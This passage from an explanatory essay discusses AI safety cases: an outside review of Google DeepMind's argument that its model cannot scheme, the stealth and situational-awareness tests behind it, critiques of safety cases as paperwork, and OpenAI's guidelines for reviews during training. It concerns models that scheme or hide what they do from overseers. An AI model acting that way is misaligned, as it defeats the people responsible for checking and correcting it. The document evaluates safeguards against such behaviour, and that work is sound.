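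In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) praised this argument as unusually explicit but found that Google DeepMind hadn't stated clearly enough when it would stop being valid. Google DeepMind expected the conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but didn't tie this period to any measurable limit. During those months, the company would be working to improve planning and other useful skills that also make scheming easier.

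The reviewers recommend that every AI safety case state its *validity boundaries*, meaning the model version, uses and levels of capability it covers. It should also list events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test scores, a wider release or a newly reported threat. Developers should have a process for updating the case after incidents and near misses. Otherwise, they warn, even a well-made safety case "degrades silently" as the system changes. For the airline, the boundaries might be version 4 of the agent, its current tools, and 50,000 conversations a month.

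The review also shows why developers shouldn't judge how much evidence they have by the number of tests. Google DeepMind used 11 tests of situational awareness, but nine of them checked whether the model would realise that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. A model that learned to do this could make all nine results out of date at once. The reviewers thought that the 11 tests amounted to about three distinct ones.

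They rated how strongly the tests supported each claim using five categories, from strong support to evidence against, rather than publish numerical estimates. Such numbers would have depended on subjective judgements and overlapping evidence, and the main dispute was whether the tests measured the right abilities. They rated support as moderate for the claim that the model did badly on the stealth tests, but weak for the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. It seems sensible for the airline, too, to use numbers to track whether an indicator is getting worse, and words to record how far that indicator represents the harm the airline cares about.

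Barrett and colleagues judged Google DeepMind's safety case by the standards for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether the company had used it for one or meant it as research. Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. If a safety case were valid for four months and a similar review began the day it was published, only about a month would remain when the review ended. Reviewers would need to start earlier or concentrate on what had changed since the last version.

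### Hazards that nobody included

An automatic update can't reveal a hazard that the safety case leaves out, because every indicator belongs to a claim already in the case. If the airline's case covers only refunds, confidence in it could rise every week while the agent was giving customers' travel plans to strangers. Lee and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every hazard of an AI system before use, because developers discover some of its abilities only by testing it in realistic conditions.

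The outside reviewers found a gap of this kind in Google DeepMind's argument, pointing out that people have caused large losses without any stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. New results from the stealth tests would not reveal the risk of a similar mistake by an AI system with similar access, so the developers would have to change the argument itself.

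Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers list the ways a system could cause harm before reading the developer's list, so that the developer's assumptions don't limit what they include. The airline could do this once a year with a few of its refund and security staff. It could also match every incident to a claim in its safety case. If an incident matched none, the case would need a new claim, with its own evidence and indicator.

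### Safety cases as paperwork

Critics of safety cases worry more broadly that a company that has to write a document showing that its system is safe may look for evidence that supports this conclusion, then file the document away. Safety engineers use the term *paper safety* for a document that merely approves a decision already made, and *shelf-ware* for one that nobody reads afterwards. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad effects on how developers reason, and argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Another group of critics understood the approach to mean that testing can stop once a developer has made a convincing case.

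Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, reply that these are faults of badly made safety cases. In industries such as nuclear power, where Britain formally introduced safety cases in 1965, engineers start one early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. They log hazards, record what they did about each one, and name a person responsible for accepting the remaining risk. To argue that an aircraft is safe, they cite the design decisions that made a crash unlikely as well as tests in which it didn't crash.

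Feakins and colleagues agree with much of the criticism of AI safety cases. They object that developers start most of these cases after building the model, and use them only to argue that it is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. They would add evidence from earlier stages, such as decisions about what to leave out of the training data, and from monitoring after release.

This is a good answer to the claim that a safety case lets testing stop, since maintaining a case throughout a system's life requires more testing. It is a less convincing answer to the worry about paperwork. Feakins and colleagues describe how engineers should use safety cases, but they offer no evidence that AI companies under commercial pressure would use them that way. They also don't address the problems with automatic numerical updates. Barrett and colleagues accept that a safety case doesn't ensure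 that decision-makers understand the risks, and they advise reviewers to look for signs that people in the company actually use it.

### OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases

OpenAI wants developers to start writing safety cases before a model is finished. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still writing a framework for the practice.

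*OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes guidelines that offer some protection against safety cases that exist only on paper. Under these guidelines, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers in charge of the run should be accountable for the safety case, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. This rule works like a leading indicator with a preset response, so a busy team can't simply overlook a warning.

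In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company trains models to behave as intended, restricts what they can access, blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitors what models do. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the safety reviews between stages must assess both the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model if the evidence is insufficient. A safety case would be useful in these reviews because it would show which safeguard each conclusion depends on.

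The September guidelines partly do what Feakins and colleagues want, because the safety argument would start during training and could affect what happens next. But the managers with a veto would still work for the company that wants to complete the training run. A record of how often a weak safety case had stopped or changed a run would show better than the rules do whether the reviews influence decisions.
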